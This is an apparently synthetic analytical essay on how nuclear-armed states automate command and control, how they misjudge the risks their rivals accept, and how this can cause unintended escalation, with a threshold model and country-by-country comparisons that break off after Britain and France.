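# How nuclear-armed states misjudge the risks their rivals accept in automating command and control, and how this can cause unintended escalation

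## Nuclear command, automation and the kinds of unintended escalation

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, procedures and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit the order. The nine nuclear-armed states differ in how much of this work they automate and how much risk of accident they accept in return. A government that misjudges the risk its rival has accepted may take a step that starts a nuclear escalation neither side wanted.

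Automation here means that a machine performs a task by itself once something has started it. The machine may follow fixed if-then rules, as Cold War equipment did, or run a model trained on data, as much of modern AI does. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out that rule-based systems have worked in nuclear operations for decades. Such systems are often reliable in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones, because they can only follow the rules they have.

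### From sensor to launch

The American system is a convenient example because so much about it is public. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components, which the United States added piece by piece from the 1950s on, without designing the system as a whole.

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. An intercontinental missile arrives in less than thirty minutes, so the first alert is automatic. Computers issue it when a heat signature or a trajectory passes a preset threshold. In the United States, at least two independent kinds of sensor must detect the threat before an alert goes out (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*).

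Such a cross-check exposed a false alarm in November 1979. A war exercise tape, loaded by mistake at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, had fed a fictitious nuclear attack into the warning system, and only a separate check of the radars showed that the attack was not real. John Borrie recounts the case in his chapter of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (edited by Boulanin, 2019), and adds that the Soviet warning system did not always have this second source. The 1979 alarm was a false positive, a warning of an attack that is not happening, whereas a false negative is a failure to warn of a real attack.

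In the next stage, assessment, software merges the raw feeds, calculates where each weapon is heading and when it will land, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine. Human analysts check the results, but in the minutes available they rely on the software for most of the calculation. Such programs are decision-support systems, which gather information, interpret it or recommend actions, but give no orders. Saltini and colleagues expect newer AI to be used mainly in warning and decision support, for example to combine data from many sensors faster and to propose courses of action. They cite the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, who told Congress in 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising NC3 and that humans would keep the final say.

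People decide whether to use nuclear weapons, though software can quickly set out the options. In the United States, only the President can order nuclear use. Harvey's 2019 paper on the American system lists as one of its basic functions a conference at which the President and senior advisers assess the attack and choose a response. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the briefing for such a decision covers the likelihood that nuclear weapons would achieve the objective, as well as the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal consequences. India and Pakistan assign the decision to collective bodies instead of one person.

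After the President has decided, machines again do much of the work. Pre-programmed systems compose and authenticate the order, which Americans call an emergency action message. Horowitz and colleagues describe an early example of automatic transmission, a network that the US Air Force's bomber and missile command brought into service in 1968. Once a person had started it, it could deliver the message even if an attack then destroyed the command centres. Very-low-frequency transmitters reach submarines under water, and relay aircraft can replace ground stations. From the 1960s the United States also had rockets used only to broadcast launch codes from the sky.

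After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, and American missiles are now reportedly aimed at the open ocean. Both countries gave up little by doing this, because their computers could reportedly restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. Russian missiles are said to revert automatically to those targets if launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still head for the United States. After liftoff, a ballistic missile guides itself and cannot be recalled.

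Borrie compares nuclear command and control to a dumb-bell. The weights are detection and response, both highly automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, where, as far as outsiders know, human judgement still prevails, although software clearly now has a role in assessment. He worries that the bar will shorten until the weights touch, so that a fault in detection passes directly into response.

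States have kept the bar largely by choice. Boulanin, in his own chapter, judges machine learning too unpredictable for nuclear command but thinks that fairly traditional rule-based programs would be enough to automate it further. He thinks states hold back because there seems to be general agreement that they should not do it. If he is right, a rival's technical level is a poor guide to how far it has automated nuclear command, and judging that would require knowing what risks it has decided to accept.

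### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists describe human involvement in an automated system by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a step cannot go ahead until a person acts, for example by turning a key. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With humans out of the loop, the machine runs unsupervised, at least for a time. One command system can combine all three, so saying that it has a "human in the loop" means little without specifying the step.

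It can also provide less protection than it appears to, because the person who must authorise a launch may have neither the time nor the information to question the machine's output. Borrie cites the view of Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, that crews in a missile bunker who launch on preset instructions when certain conditions are met are really part of an automated system. Operators may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgement.

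### Always and never

Every nuclear command must ensure that its weapons always work when the legitimate authority gives the order, whatever the enemy has already destroyed, and never go off without that order, whether through accident, theft or a rogue officer. The political scientists Peter Feaver and Scott Sagan both wrote about the conflict between these demands, and Sagan concluded that an organisation cannot fully meet both. For instance, a coded lock on a warhead helps prevent unauthorised use, but it is one more part that can fail when the real order comes.

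Automation can make a mistaken launch either less or more likely. Horowitz and colleagues note that a faster, shorter launch procedure gives leaders more time to weigh an ambiguous warning. But it also has fewer steps at which anyone could catch a mistake. How a state handles this trade-off depends on its risk acceptance, meaning how much danger of accident or unintended use it tolerates in exchange for surer retaliation or stronger threats.

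The "always" requirement matters most to a state that fears a surprise attack. Deterrence between nuclear powers rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by shooting first. A government that doubts its own second-strike capability can hide its weapons better, for example in submarines, or change the rules for using them. The main rule changes all make "never" harder to guarantee.

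Launch on warning means firing back after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. It saves the missiles from destruction in their silos but makes the decision to fire depend on the sensors being right. The United States and Russia still kept part of their forces ready to launch this way when Borrie wrote in 2019. He illustrates how little time it leaves with a false alarm from 1980. In the early hours of 3 June, NORAD telephoned the American national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 220 incoming Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell President Carter, who would have had a few minutes to decide how to respond, when a third call informed him that it was a false alarm. Technicians traced the error to a failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

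Pre-delegation gives lower-ranking commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under set conditions, for example when nuclear explosions have occurred and they cannot reach the capital. An enemy can then no longer hope to paralyse the arsenal by killing the leadership, but more people could fire by mistake.

Like pre-delegation, a dead hand system is meant to ensure retaliation if the national leadership is destroyed or cut off, but some or all of its steps run automatically. A human officer may still take the last step, in which case the system closely resembles pre-delegation with sensors added.

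### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and nuclear war is its most extreme form. The three kinds of escalation differ in what the actor intended. The examples here are invented.

Escalation is deliberate when a state knows that its action will intensify the conflict. For example, a government that is losing a conventional war might explode a nuclear weapon over empty sea to frighten its enemy into a ceasefire.

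In inadvertent escalation, a state acts intentionally but does not know that its action crosses the rival's threshold. For example, an air force might bomb a radar that it takes for part of the local air defences. If the radar also feeds the enemy's nuclear warning system, the enemy could conclude that the attack is meant to blind it before a first strike. This mistake is easy to make because many NC3 components serve both conventional and nuclear missions, as Saltini and colleagues stress.

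Accidental escalation results from an act the state never intended, caused by malfunction, human error or loss of control over its forces. For example, a software fault during an exercise might send a live order to a missile battery, and the crew fires.

Unintended escalation includes both inadvertent and accidental escalation. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, but they find cases of unintended escalation in crises and in wars already under way. Accidents have also repeatedly raised tension between states. It is hard to tell from so few cases whether the absence of an accidental war is due to good safeguards or good luck.

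### The claim of 2019

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (a political scientist and two defence analysts) discuss Perimeter, a partly automated dead hand system that the Soviet Union reportedly built without telling the United States. They argue more generally that countries may see the role of automation in nuclear command very differently, so a state may "misestimate or misunderstand the risks an adversary is willing to run" to strengthen its deterrent. They write that such misjudgments raise the chances of accidental or inadvertent escalation.

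The claim packs four links into two sentences:

1. Nuclear-armed states weigh the benefits and dangers of automation differently.
2. Each sees little of the other's actual arrangements.
3. One of them misjudges the risks that the other has accepted.
4. It acts on the error, and the act leads to escalation that it did not intend.

The paper does not spell all of this out. It brings in secrecy through the Perimeter story around the claim, and it goes straight from the misunderstanding to the higher chance of escalation without mentioning the dangerous act in between. It also does not explain how the misunderstanding arises. One likely route is mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons and weighs risks as one does oneself. A government that would never let a machine near the launch decision may assume the same of its rival. A state could also make the opposite error and think its rival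 more reckless than it is.

There is some support for the claims that nuclear-armed states differ in their attitudes to automation and that outsiders find their systems hard to assess. Drawing on a workshop of fifty specialists, Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) reported in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* that national NC3 systems are technically dissimilar, sit in different political cultures and share no common performance standards. These differences make different attitudes to automation plausible but do not prove them. The report also notes that secrecy limits what outside researchers can claim. Boulanin gives another reason for caution, which also applies to governments. Software offers little that a rival can count or photograph, so it is hard to judge from outside what a system can do.

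Horowitz and colleagues assert the claim briefly, with a "may" in each sentence. They base it on a single case and do not test it. Because they claim only that the chances are higher, each link in the argument has to hold only sometimes. But no link follows from the one before, so each needs its own evidence. Two governments can disagree about automation and still judge each other correctly, and a government can misjudge its rival for decades without doing anything dangerous as a result.

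## Why one state accepts risks from automation that another refuses

Horowitz and colleagues hypothesized in 2019 that the less a state trusts its second strike, the more risk of accident it may accept from automation. A government that is sure it could retaliate after any attack gains little from a faster or more automatic command system, so it has little reason to risk the accidents such a system might cause. The gain is much larger if a government fears losing its missiles or leaders in the first half-hour of a war, and it may accept some extra danger in return.

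Such a government could automate its early warning to respond sooner, automate more of its targeting, or make its launch procedure more automatic. It could also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft, which are harder to catch on the ground because they can stay airborne longer. Horowitz and colleagues report that crews had flown B-2 bombers for at most 40 hours at a stretch, while uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80. They do not expect any country to take all of these steps at once.

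Whether a state accepts a risk from automation depends on how it weighs false alarms against missed attacks. Because sensors are imperfect, setting a warning system to reduce one error increases the other. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) describes this trade-off and counts an alert that arrives too late as a missed one. A state with submarines hidden at sea can miss an attack and still retaliate, so it can guard mainly against false alarms. A state whose whole force sits in a few known places may be unable to retaliate after a missed attack, so it has to give more weight to detecting one. Chinese officials, for example, reportedly worry more about missed attacks than about false alarms.

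*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026, *Texas National Security Review*) restates the hypothesis for modern AI. Horowitz narrows it to dangerous uses of AI, meaning those that make escalation at machine speed more likely. He also specifies that the relevant confidence is the confidence a state has apart from any use of AI. He contrasts senior American officials' apparent lack of enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions with Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted to automate. These examples illustrate the hypothesis but do not test it, and Horowitz calls the matter an "empirical question".

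Both versions depend on what a government believes its rival can do. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that AI will let anyone find and destroy all of a rival's submarines or mobile missiles. But a government that wrongly believes its rival can do this may still raise its alert level or delegate launch authority.

### When to act on a doubtful warning

A short calculation shows how two sensible governments can respond differently to the same alarm. Suppose a warning comes in and a government must decide whether to act on it, by raising its alert level or delegating launch authority. The decision depends on three quantities:

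- p is the probability that the warning is real. Nobody has a record of nuclear attacks from which to count frequencies, so p is a degree of belief, which is how *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats it.
- F is the cost of acting on a false warning. A higher alert may frighten the rival into raising its own, for example, and delegation lets more people fire by mistake.
- M is the cost of failing to act on a true warning. It leaves out the damage that the attack would do in any case and covers only what timely action would have saved.

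If the government acts, it loses F only when the warning is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it waits, it loses M only when the warning is real, so its expected cost is pM. Acting is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

Medicine has long had a rule of this kind. *The threshold model revisited* credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat a patient for malaria, which can kill quickly, even when malaria is not very probable, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* proposes a related test for detecting military attacks. The threshold can also be written as 1 / (1 + M/F), which matches the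 formula in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* and makes it easier to see that only the ratio of M to F matters.

Suppose a false alarm would do two states equal harm, with F = 100. The secure state can retaliate whatever happens, so a missed warning would do it little harm, say M = 10. Its threshold is 100/110, or about 0.91. The insecure state could lose most of its arsenal, so M = 300 and its threshold is 100/400, or 0.25. If the probability that a warning is real were between 0.25 and 0.91, the insecure state would act and the secure one would wait.

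The numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Both states are rational, because each picks the option with the lower expected loss. At p = 0.5, either state would lose an average of 50 by acting. The secure state would lose an average of 5 by waiting, and the insecure state would lose 150.

For a launch, F would be much larger, because firing on a false warning would start a nuclear war. With F = 30,000 and M = 300, the threshold is 0.99, so even the insecure state should be nearly certain of an attack before it fires. Insecurity therefore matters most for steps with a smaller F, such as alerts and delegation, though these may make a later accident more likely.

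Sensor quality also matters. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compares four possible American policies for responding to a missile attack, and makes the choice between them depend partly on the reliability of the warnings. Very good sensors would push p close to 0 or 1, where the secure and the insecure state would do the same thing.

The formula also does not specify whose threshold applies. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. By the numbers above, an insecure state should have acted on that estimate. Petrov reported a malfunction instead, and he was right. An officer may apply a different threshold from his government's, while an automatic trigger fires at the one the government set in advance. An insecure government might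 prefer the trigger for that reason.

M and F also affect whether a state would want such a machine at all. Suppose an automatic trigger would raise the chance of responding in time to a real attack by 20 percentage points, and the chance of responding to a false alarm during a crisis by one percentage point. If q is the probability that the crisis will bring an attack, the machine is worth having when 0.20 × qM is greater than 0.01 × (1 − q)F. With the values above, the secure state would want it only if it thought q was above one in three, while the insecure state would want it if it thought q was above about 1.6 per cent.

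### Other reasons to accept the risk

A state with plenty of weapons that would survive an attack may still fear decapitation, an attack that kills everyone entitled to order their use. This fear raises M just as vulnerable missiles do, but building more submarines does not remove it. The Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* recounts an argument that nobody could rule out an attack paralysing NC3, and that retaliation through a damaged system would be much less effective. Horowitz grants that a military that truly feared decapitation might, in theory, automate its early warning completely, but he doubts that it would, because militaries increasingly know how algorithms fail.

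Autocrats often promote officers for loyalty over competence to prevent coups, and they may also worry that their soldiers would refuse an order to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that such leaders might therefore want as few people as possible between themselves and the launch. A machine cannot join a coup, so automation would suit them better than pre-delegation, which gives authority to the people they distrust. But Horowitz also thinks autocrats might hold back from automating because they dislike giving up control, to machines as much as to people, and because many of them rely on several armed forces that check one another, an arrangement that is hard to reconcile with centralising control in one automated system.

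A state that expects to lose a conventional war may turn to nuclear weapons sooner. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a weaker, risk-tolerant state might automate part of its nuclear command so that a stronger enemy cannot tell what would trigger a launch and therefore limits its attack. Faster conventional warfare adds to the pressure to automate if leaders fear losing before they have time to make decisions. On the other hand, nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, as Horowitz points out, and cheap robotics could narrow the gap between strong and weak armies.

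A state's tolerance for risk in nuclear command and control can change over time. In the 1950s, the United States planned to use nuclear weapons to offset the larger conventional forces of the Soviet Union and its allies. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

A government may also automate to make others believe its threats. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but a leader who has handed the decision to a machine can no longer back down. Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to test whether this works. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of help, and the kind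 of threat varied at random. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. Automated threats did somewhat better than explicit threats under human control, but the evidence was inconsistent across the three samples.

The public also thought an automated threat was more likely to end in accidental nuclear use, but the MPs did not. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that states may have an incentive to automate. This conclusion is fair but modest, because the experiments measured how the targets of a hypothetical threat respond, not what a government would risk to make one.

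States also differ in how well they expect their machines to work. Horowitz writes that people trust many technologies too much early on, and he and Lauren Kahn found this overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. National experience may also matter. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, may have been too ready to believe a computer program that compared Soviet and American power. A government with too much faith in its engineers takes risks it fails to see, but a rival looking at the finished system could hardly tell that the government hadn't accepted them knowingly.

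### How well the hypothesis holds up

The weakest assumption in the worked example is that F is the same for both states. A weak state that raises its alert on a false alarm may provoke the attack it fears from an enemy able to disarm it. If that made its F 3,000 instead of 100, its threshold would rise to 0.91, the same as the secure state's. Insecurity can therefore make a government more cautious about false alarms as well as more afraid of missed attacks, and the hypothesis holds only if the second effect is larger.

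Insecure states also have particular reasons to distrust machines. An enemy advanced enough to threaten their missiles may also be able to hack or deceive their warning software. Another reason to distrust modern AI is that developers would have to train a warning model on simulated attacks. Horowitz argues more generally that militaries want weapons that work and that leaders avoid limiting their own options in a conflict.

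Even a pressing need may not overcome distrust of a new technology. Horowitz gives the example of leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who stuck to familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. Their distrust probably made the army fight worse. An insecure nuclear power could make a similar choice, and would then look more cautious than the hypothesis implies.

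Secure states also automate for speed, as the United States has done with missile warning and retargeting. Horowitz and colleagues can reasonably reply that their hypothesis concerns only risky automation, which need not include these systems. But they then need a definition of "risky" that does not depend on who adopted the system. If analysts label a system risky because an insecure state built it, no evidence could disprove the hypothesis.

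Organisations may also adopt automation for reasons that have little to do with strategy, such as replacing worn-out equipment with digital systems or attracting money with a fashionable technology. Horowitz and colleagues themselves expect automation to creep into nuclear operations as states modernise their forces. Habit can also preserve a risky arrangement after the reason for it has faded. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the United States worried in the 1970s that a Soviet surprise attack on its missiles and command posts would leave it unable to retaliate. The article describes the present American posture, which requires a decision on retaliation under great time pressure, as a remnant of the Cold War. If so, the posture may have begun for the reason the second-strike hypothesis gives and persisted through organisational inertia.

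These explanations would leave different traces:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Doubts about the second strike | Risky automation follows a loss of confidence and slows once the state has safer weapons, such as submarines at sea |
| Fear of decapitation | Automation concentrates on transmitting orders and transferring authority, even when the weapons are safe |
| Fear of coups or disobedience | Machines replace crews after trouble at home, whatever the foreign threat |
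| Conventional inferiority | Automation rises and falls with the conventional balance |
| Wish to make threats believable | The state advertises the system to its enemies |
| Too much faith in engineers | The state fields systems after little testing, and its internal papers hardly discuss accidents |
| Organisational routine | Timing follows budgets and replacement cycles, in secure and insecure states alike |

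Comparing countries can explain only so much, because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and the explanations overlap. North Korea is an autocracy with a small arsenal and far stronger enemies, so nearly every row of the table predicts risky automation there. Russia also fits more than one explanation. Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its perceived conventional inferiority to the United States rather than to doubt about its second strike, although Russian leaders reportedly fear for their deterrent as well.

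Following one state over time would be more informative, especially if its confidence that its weapons would survive an attack changed while its type of government did not. Researchers would need evidence of that confidence from before the decision to automate, such as internal assessments of how many weapons would survive. Inferring it from the automation itself would assume what they set out to prove. Records of the decision would help most, because they could show whether officials argued about missed attacks, disloyal officers or the cost of replacing old computers, but governments keep most such records secret.

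## How the nuclear-armed states differ on automation

Public evidence about automation in nuclear command is uneven. American commanders testify to Congress about their plans for AI, while outsiders know almost nothing about how North Korea would transmit a launch order. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) surveyed three of the nine nuclear-armed states for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and found that the United States publishes by far the most on the subject, with China "a distant second". The table therefore separates published texts and known weapons from what governments claim about themselves and from what outsiders infer.

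| State | On record | Official claim | Outside inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack; only the President can order nuclear use | A human stays in the loop | Reluctant to automate launch or arm drones with nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Policy of keeping enemies uncertain; Poseidon underwater drone | Perimeter still works | Accepts risks that Americans would refuse |
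| China | General principles, few details of command | No first use; human control of "relevant" weapons | Moving towards launch on warning |
| Britain and France | Joint paper of 2022 with the United States | Human control of nuclear use | Little need for automatic launch |
| North Korea | Law of 2022 on automatic strikes | The strikes would really happen | Fears decapitation; machinery unknown |
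| India | Civilian council authorises use | No first use; almost nothing on nuclear AI | AI mainly in conventional forces |
| Pakistan | Collective body decides on use | AI in nuclear systems is dangerous | Perhaps tempted to automate |

Israel has no row because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and so publishes no doctrine for them.

A comparison also has to cover more than who gives the launch order. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the danger of using AI in nuclear command and control depends on the role of humans, how far the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. Two countries might both reserve the launch decision for their president, but one could still run a much greater risk if a single program supplies everything its president knows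 about an attack.

### The United States

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the advice that comes before it, but it is unclear how much of the work behind that advice a human must do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre ask whether an officer could just give the President an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or would first have to study the data and form a judgement.

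The Trump administration published no posture review in 2025, which Saalman thinks makes it harder to tell whether American policy is changing. But General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop almost word for word to Congress in March 2025. Congress also called for this in the defence authorisation act for 2025, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes.

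The United States is strongly concerned with avoiding false alarms in early warning. Its rule that two independent kinds of sensor must detect an attack, called dual phenomenology, reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real attack. Suppose satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 100 and each miss 5 of every 100 real attacks. If their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to one day in 10,000 but raises missed attacks to almost 10 in 100.

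Depp and Scharre suggest that the United States might extend the rule to AI by using two systems with different algorithms and training data. The benefit would depend on how independent the two systems' errors were. Both would probably have to learn from simulated attacks, and designers who shared wrong assumptions could build the same blind spot into both.

The United States seems not to have adopted most of the AI it plans to use in NC3. Cotton testified that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but also that it needed more data scientists and had yet to "bridge the gap" to adopting AI in its nuclear systems. Most of the uses Saalman lists are peripheral to launching weapons, such as designing and inspecting warhead parts, diagnosing faults and planning maintenance. The Air Force is also testing uncrewed, AI-piloted aircraft that could accompany nuclear-capable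 ones. None of these uses involves a machine in deciding whether to fire, although planning or diagnostic software can still mislead the people who decide.

American officers have been especially reluctant to put nuclear weapons on drones. The new B-21 bomber will be able to fly without a crew, but in 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said it would always carry one on nuclear missions. Depp and Scharre share his caution. They point out that an armed drone, unlike a nuclear missile, can be sent out on patrol before anyone has decided to carry out a strike. Until someone makes that decision, the weapon depends on the drone's radio links and onboard software. American forces have lost control of drones before, including an RQ-170 stealth aircraft that Iran obtained in 2011. Rand's preference was not official policy when Depp and Scharre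 wrote, and they urged the government to adopt an official policy.

Some Americans have argued for much more automation. In *America Needs a Dead Hand* (August 2019), the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that new weapons were shrinking the time between the detection of an attack and its arrival, a problem they called "attack-time compression". If the President might not have time to assess the attack and respond, an enemy could begin to doubt that the United States would retaliate. They concluded that the country might need an automated response system based on AI, which they described as having "predetermined response decisions" and as a system that "detects, decides, and directs" the strategic forces (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux*, 2019).

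The reaction was mostly critical, as Lowther (2019) admitted that October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He said the provocative title was meant to draw readers to the state of American NC3. But the two men still supported the idea five years after the first article, when they published *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, which cited China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats and North Korea's growing arsenal as new reasons for it.

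The reasoning behind the American proposal for a dead hand closely follows the second-strike hypothesis, even though the United States is one of the states best able to retaliate. The proposal stems from doubt that the command system would work in time, however many weapons survived. It contradicts the Pentagon's 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop. Other Americans with similar worries have proposed different remedies. Depp and Scharre reject a dead hand and recommend a stronger second strike. Saalman describes a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, whose author warned that AI and better sensors might expose missile submarines and suggested exploring land-based missiles that can move by road.

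### Russia

Depp and Scharre base their view of Russian risk-taking on two systems, Perimeter and Poseidon. They think both show that other countries might accept risks that American policymakers would not. Scharre made the 2019 claim with two co-authors, so the article develops that claim further and is not independent support for it.

Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater drone, reportedly meant to strike the United States after a first exchange of missiles. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it. When he announced it in 2018, he presented it and other new weapons as an answer to American missile defences. This suggests that Russia built Poseidon partly because it worried about its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, although Horowitz puts more weight on the weakness of Russia's conventional forces.

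The risk Poseidon poses depends on how Russia would use it. If Russia launched it only after deciding to attack, it would resemble a very slow missile, and every nuclear power with missiles already relies on uncrewed machines for that last stage. Its slowness would still add a danger, because the two sides could agree a ceasefire while it was crossing the ocean. The risk would be far greater if Russia sent Poseidon on patrol during a crisis, because a navigation error or a broken radio link could leave a nuclear weapon loose before anyone had decided to use it. Depp and Scharre say that Russia's plans are unclear and could change. Poseidon shows that Russia is willing to build such a weapon, which American officers have resisted, but how much risk Russia has accepted remains uncertain.

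Russian and Western doctrine also define deterrence differently, according to *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), which draws on official texts, leaders' statements and other scholars' work. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" than to "deterrence". Western deterrence centres on a threat to respond if the enemy acts. The Russian concept, which entered official military doctrine in 2010, also covers active measures to limit what the enemy can do, in peace and war. It combines nuclear and conventional weapons with diplomacy and information operations.

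Zatsepina argues that this kind of deterrence relies on coercive signalling and deliberate ambiguity. The nuclear policy that Putin approved in 2024, for example, is meant to keep an adversary uncertain about the "scale, time and place" of retaliation. She connects this approach with the older Russian military concept of reflexive control, which means shaping what an opponent sees so that he decides for himself to do what Russia wants. If states build these different assumptions into software that interprets a rival's moves, she expects more misperception and more inadvertent escalation.

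Her argument is about ideas, and she makes no empirical claim about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making. A government can threaten freely while tightly restricting its automated systems, and it can keep an enemy unsure when and where it will retaliate while people make every decision. If Russia benefits from American uncertainty, it has little reason to correct an exaggerated picture of its automation, so boasts about Russian systems are poor evidence of what those systems do.

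Russian statements about AI resemble American ones. Zatsepina quotes experts from a Defence Ministry research centre who wrote in 2021 that decisions on strategic nuclear forces should "definitely" draw on AI to analyse the situation, with officials making the final decision. Cotton described American plans to Congress in similar terms. Zatsepina also cites research that found broad agreement on human control in Russian military and political circles, but also debate about automating parts of early warning and NC3. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) nevertheless worry that a country like Russia might automate nuclear use, though they consider Perimeter fundamentally defensive.

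### China

China publishes the principles of its nuclear policy but few details. In white papers from May and November 2025, the government repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first and said it keeps its arsenal at the minimum national security requires. In the November paper, it also listed the capabilities it is building, including "strategic early warning" and "rapid response".

The details of Chinese nuclear command come mainly from outsiders. Saalman cites a study prepared for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body. According to the study, orders in a nuclear war would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's top military command, to the launch units, bypassing the joint headquarters that run conventional campaigns. The study also describes a growing network of warning satellites and radars.

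The US Department of Defense has reported for several years that China is moving towards launch on warning. This is a rival's assessment, though China's emphasis on early warning and rapid response is consistent with it. "Rapid response" could also mean firing soon after the first enemy warheads have landed. Launch on warning could conflict with China's no-first-use pledge, because China would break the pledge if it fired on a false warning. It would also bring China closer to the American and Russian practice of keeping some missiles ready to fire on warning.

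Chinese officials reportedly worry about missing an attack, which would help explain such a move. Chinese academics have expressed a related fear. In a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could cause trouble just by making a country's threat of retaliation less credible, even if the country could still retaliate. They wrote that China and Russia were increasingly concerned about American technology for tracking mobile missile launchers, and that an arms race might force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems.

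Chen and Zhu reached a conclusion close to the second-strike hypothesis a year before Horowitz and colleagues published theirs, but they were predicting how states in general might behave, not describing Chinese policy. Saalman adds that such Chinese analyses draw heavily on Western writing, so the ideas an American reader finds familiar in them may partly come from American sources. A country that fears the enemy will find its launchers can build and hide more missiles, but one that fears its warning system will miss an attack needs better sensors or a greater willingness to act on doubtful warnings.

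China has so far expanded its nuclear arsenal and its warning network together. Schwartz and Horowitz expect the arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. If states that feel more secure are less willing to accept risky automation, this growth should eventually make Chinese leaders less dependent on quick warning. One reason the warning network has grown anyway may be that China has built hundreds of new silos, which are fixed targets and more useful if their missiles can be launched before an attack lands.

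Chinese specialists disagree about what AI would do to nuclear stability. Chen and Zhu thought better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries distrust each other. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Lu Chuanying, who used to head a research centre on cyberspace governance, warned in 2025 that in an emergency leaders might doubt the decisions of an opaque system, including one that controls nuclear weapons.

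China's official position is unclear. President Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but China's November 2025 white paper referred only to human control of "relevant weapons systems". Saalman sees this as a sign that the Chinese posture is ambiguous and may change. The wording may also reflect the subject of the passage, which was military AI in general. Autocrats' reluctance to give up control, which AI Frontiers also stresses, is one reason to expect China to be cautious about automation. Its "Chairman Responsibility System" concentrates military authority in Xi personally.

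### Britain and France

In a 2022 working paper on the principles of responsible nuclear powers, Britain, France and the United States agreed to maintain human control of nuclear launches. In its defence AI strategy of the same year, the British government promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This promise is narrower than the American one, which covers the information that reaches the President as well as control of the weapons. The British wording openly allows for AI elsewhere in the system.

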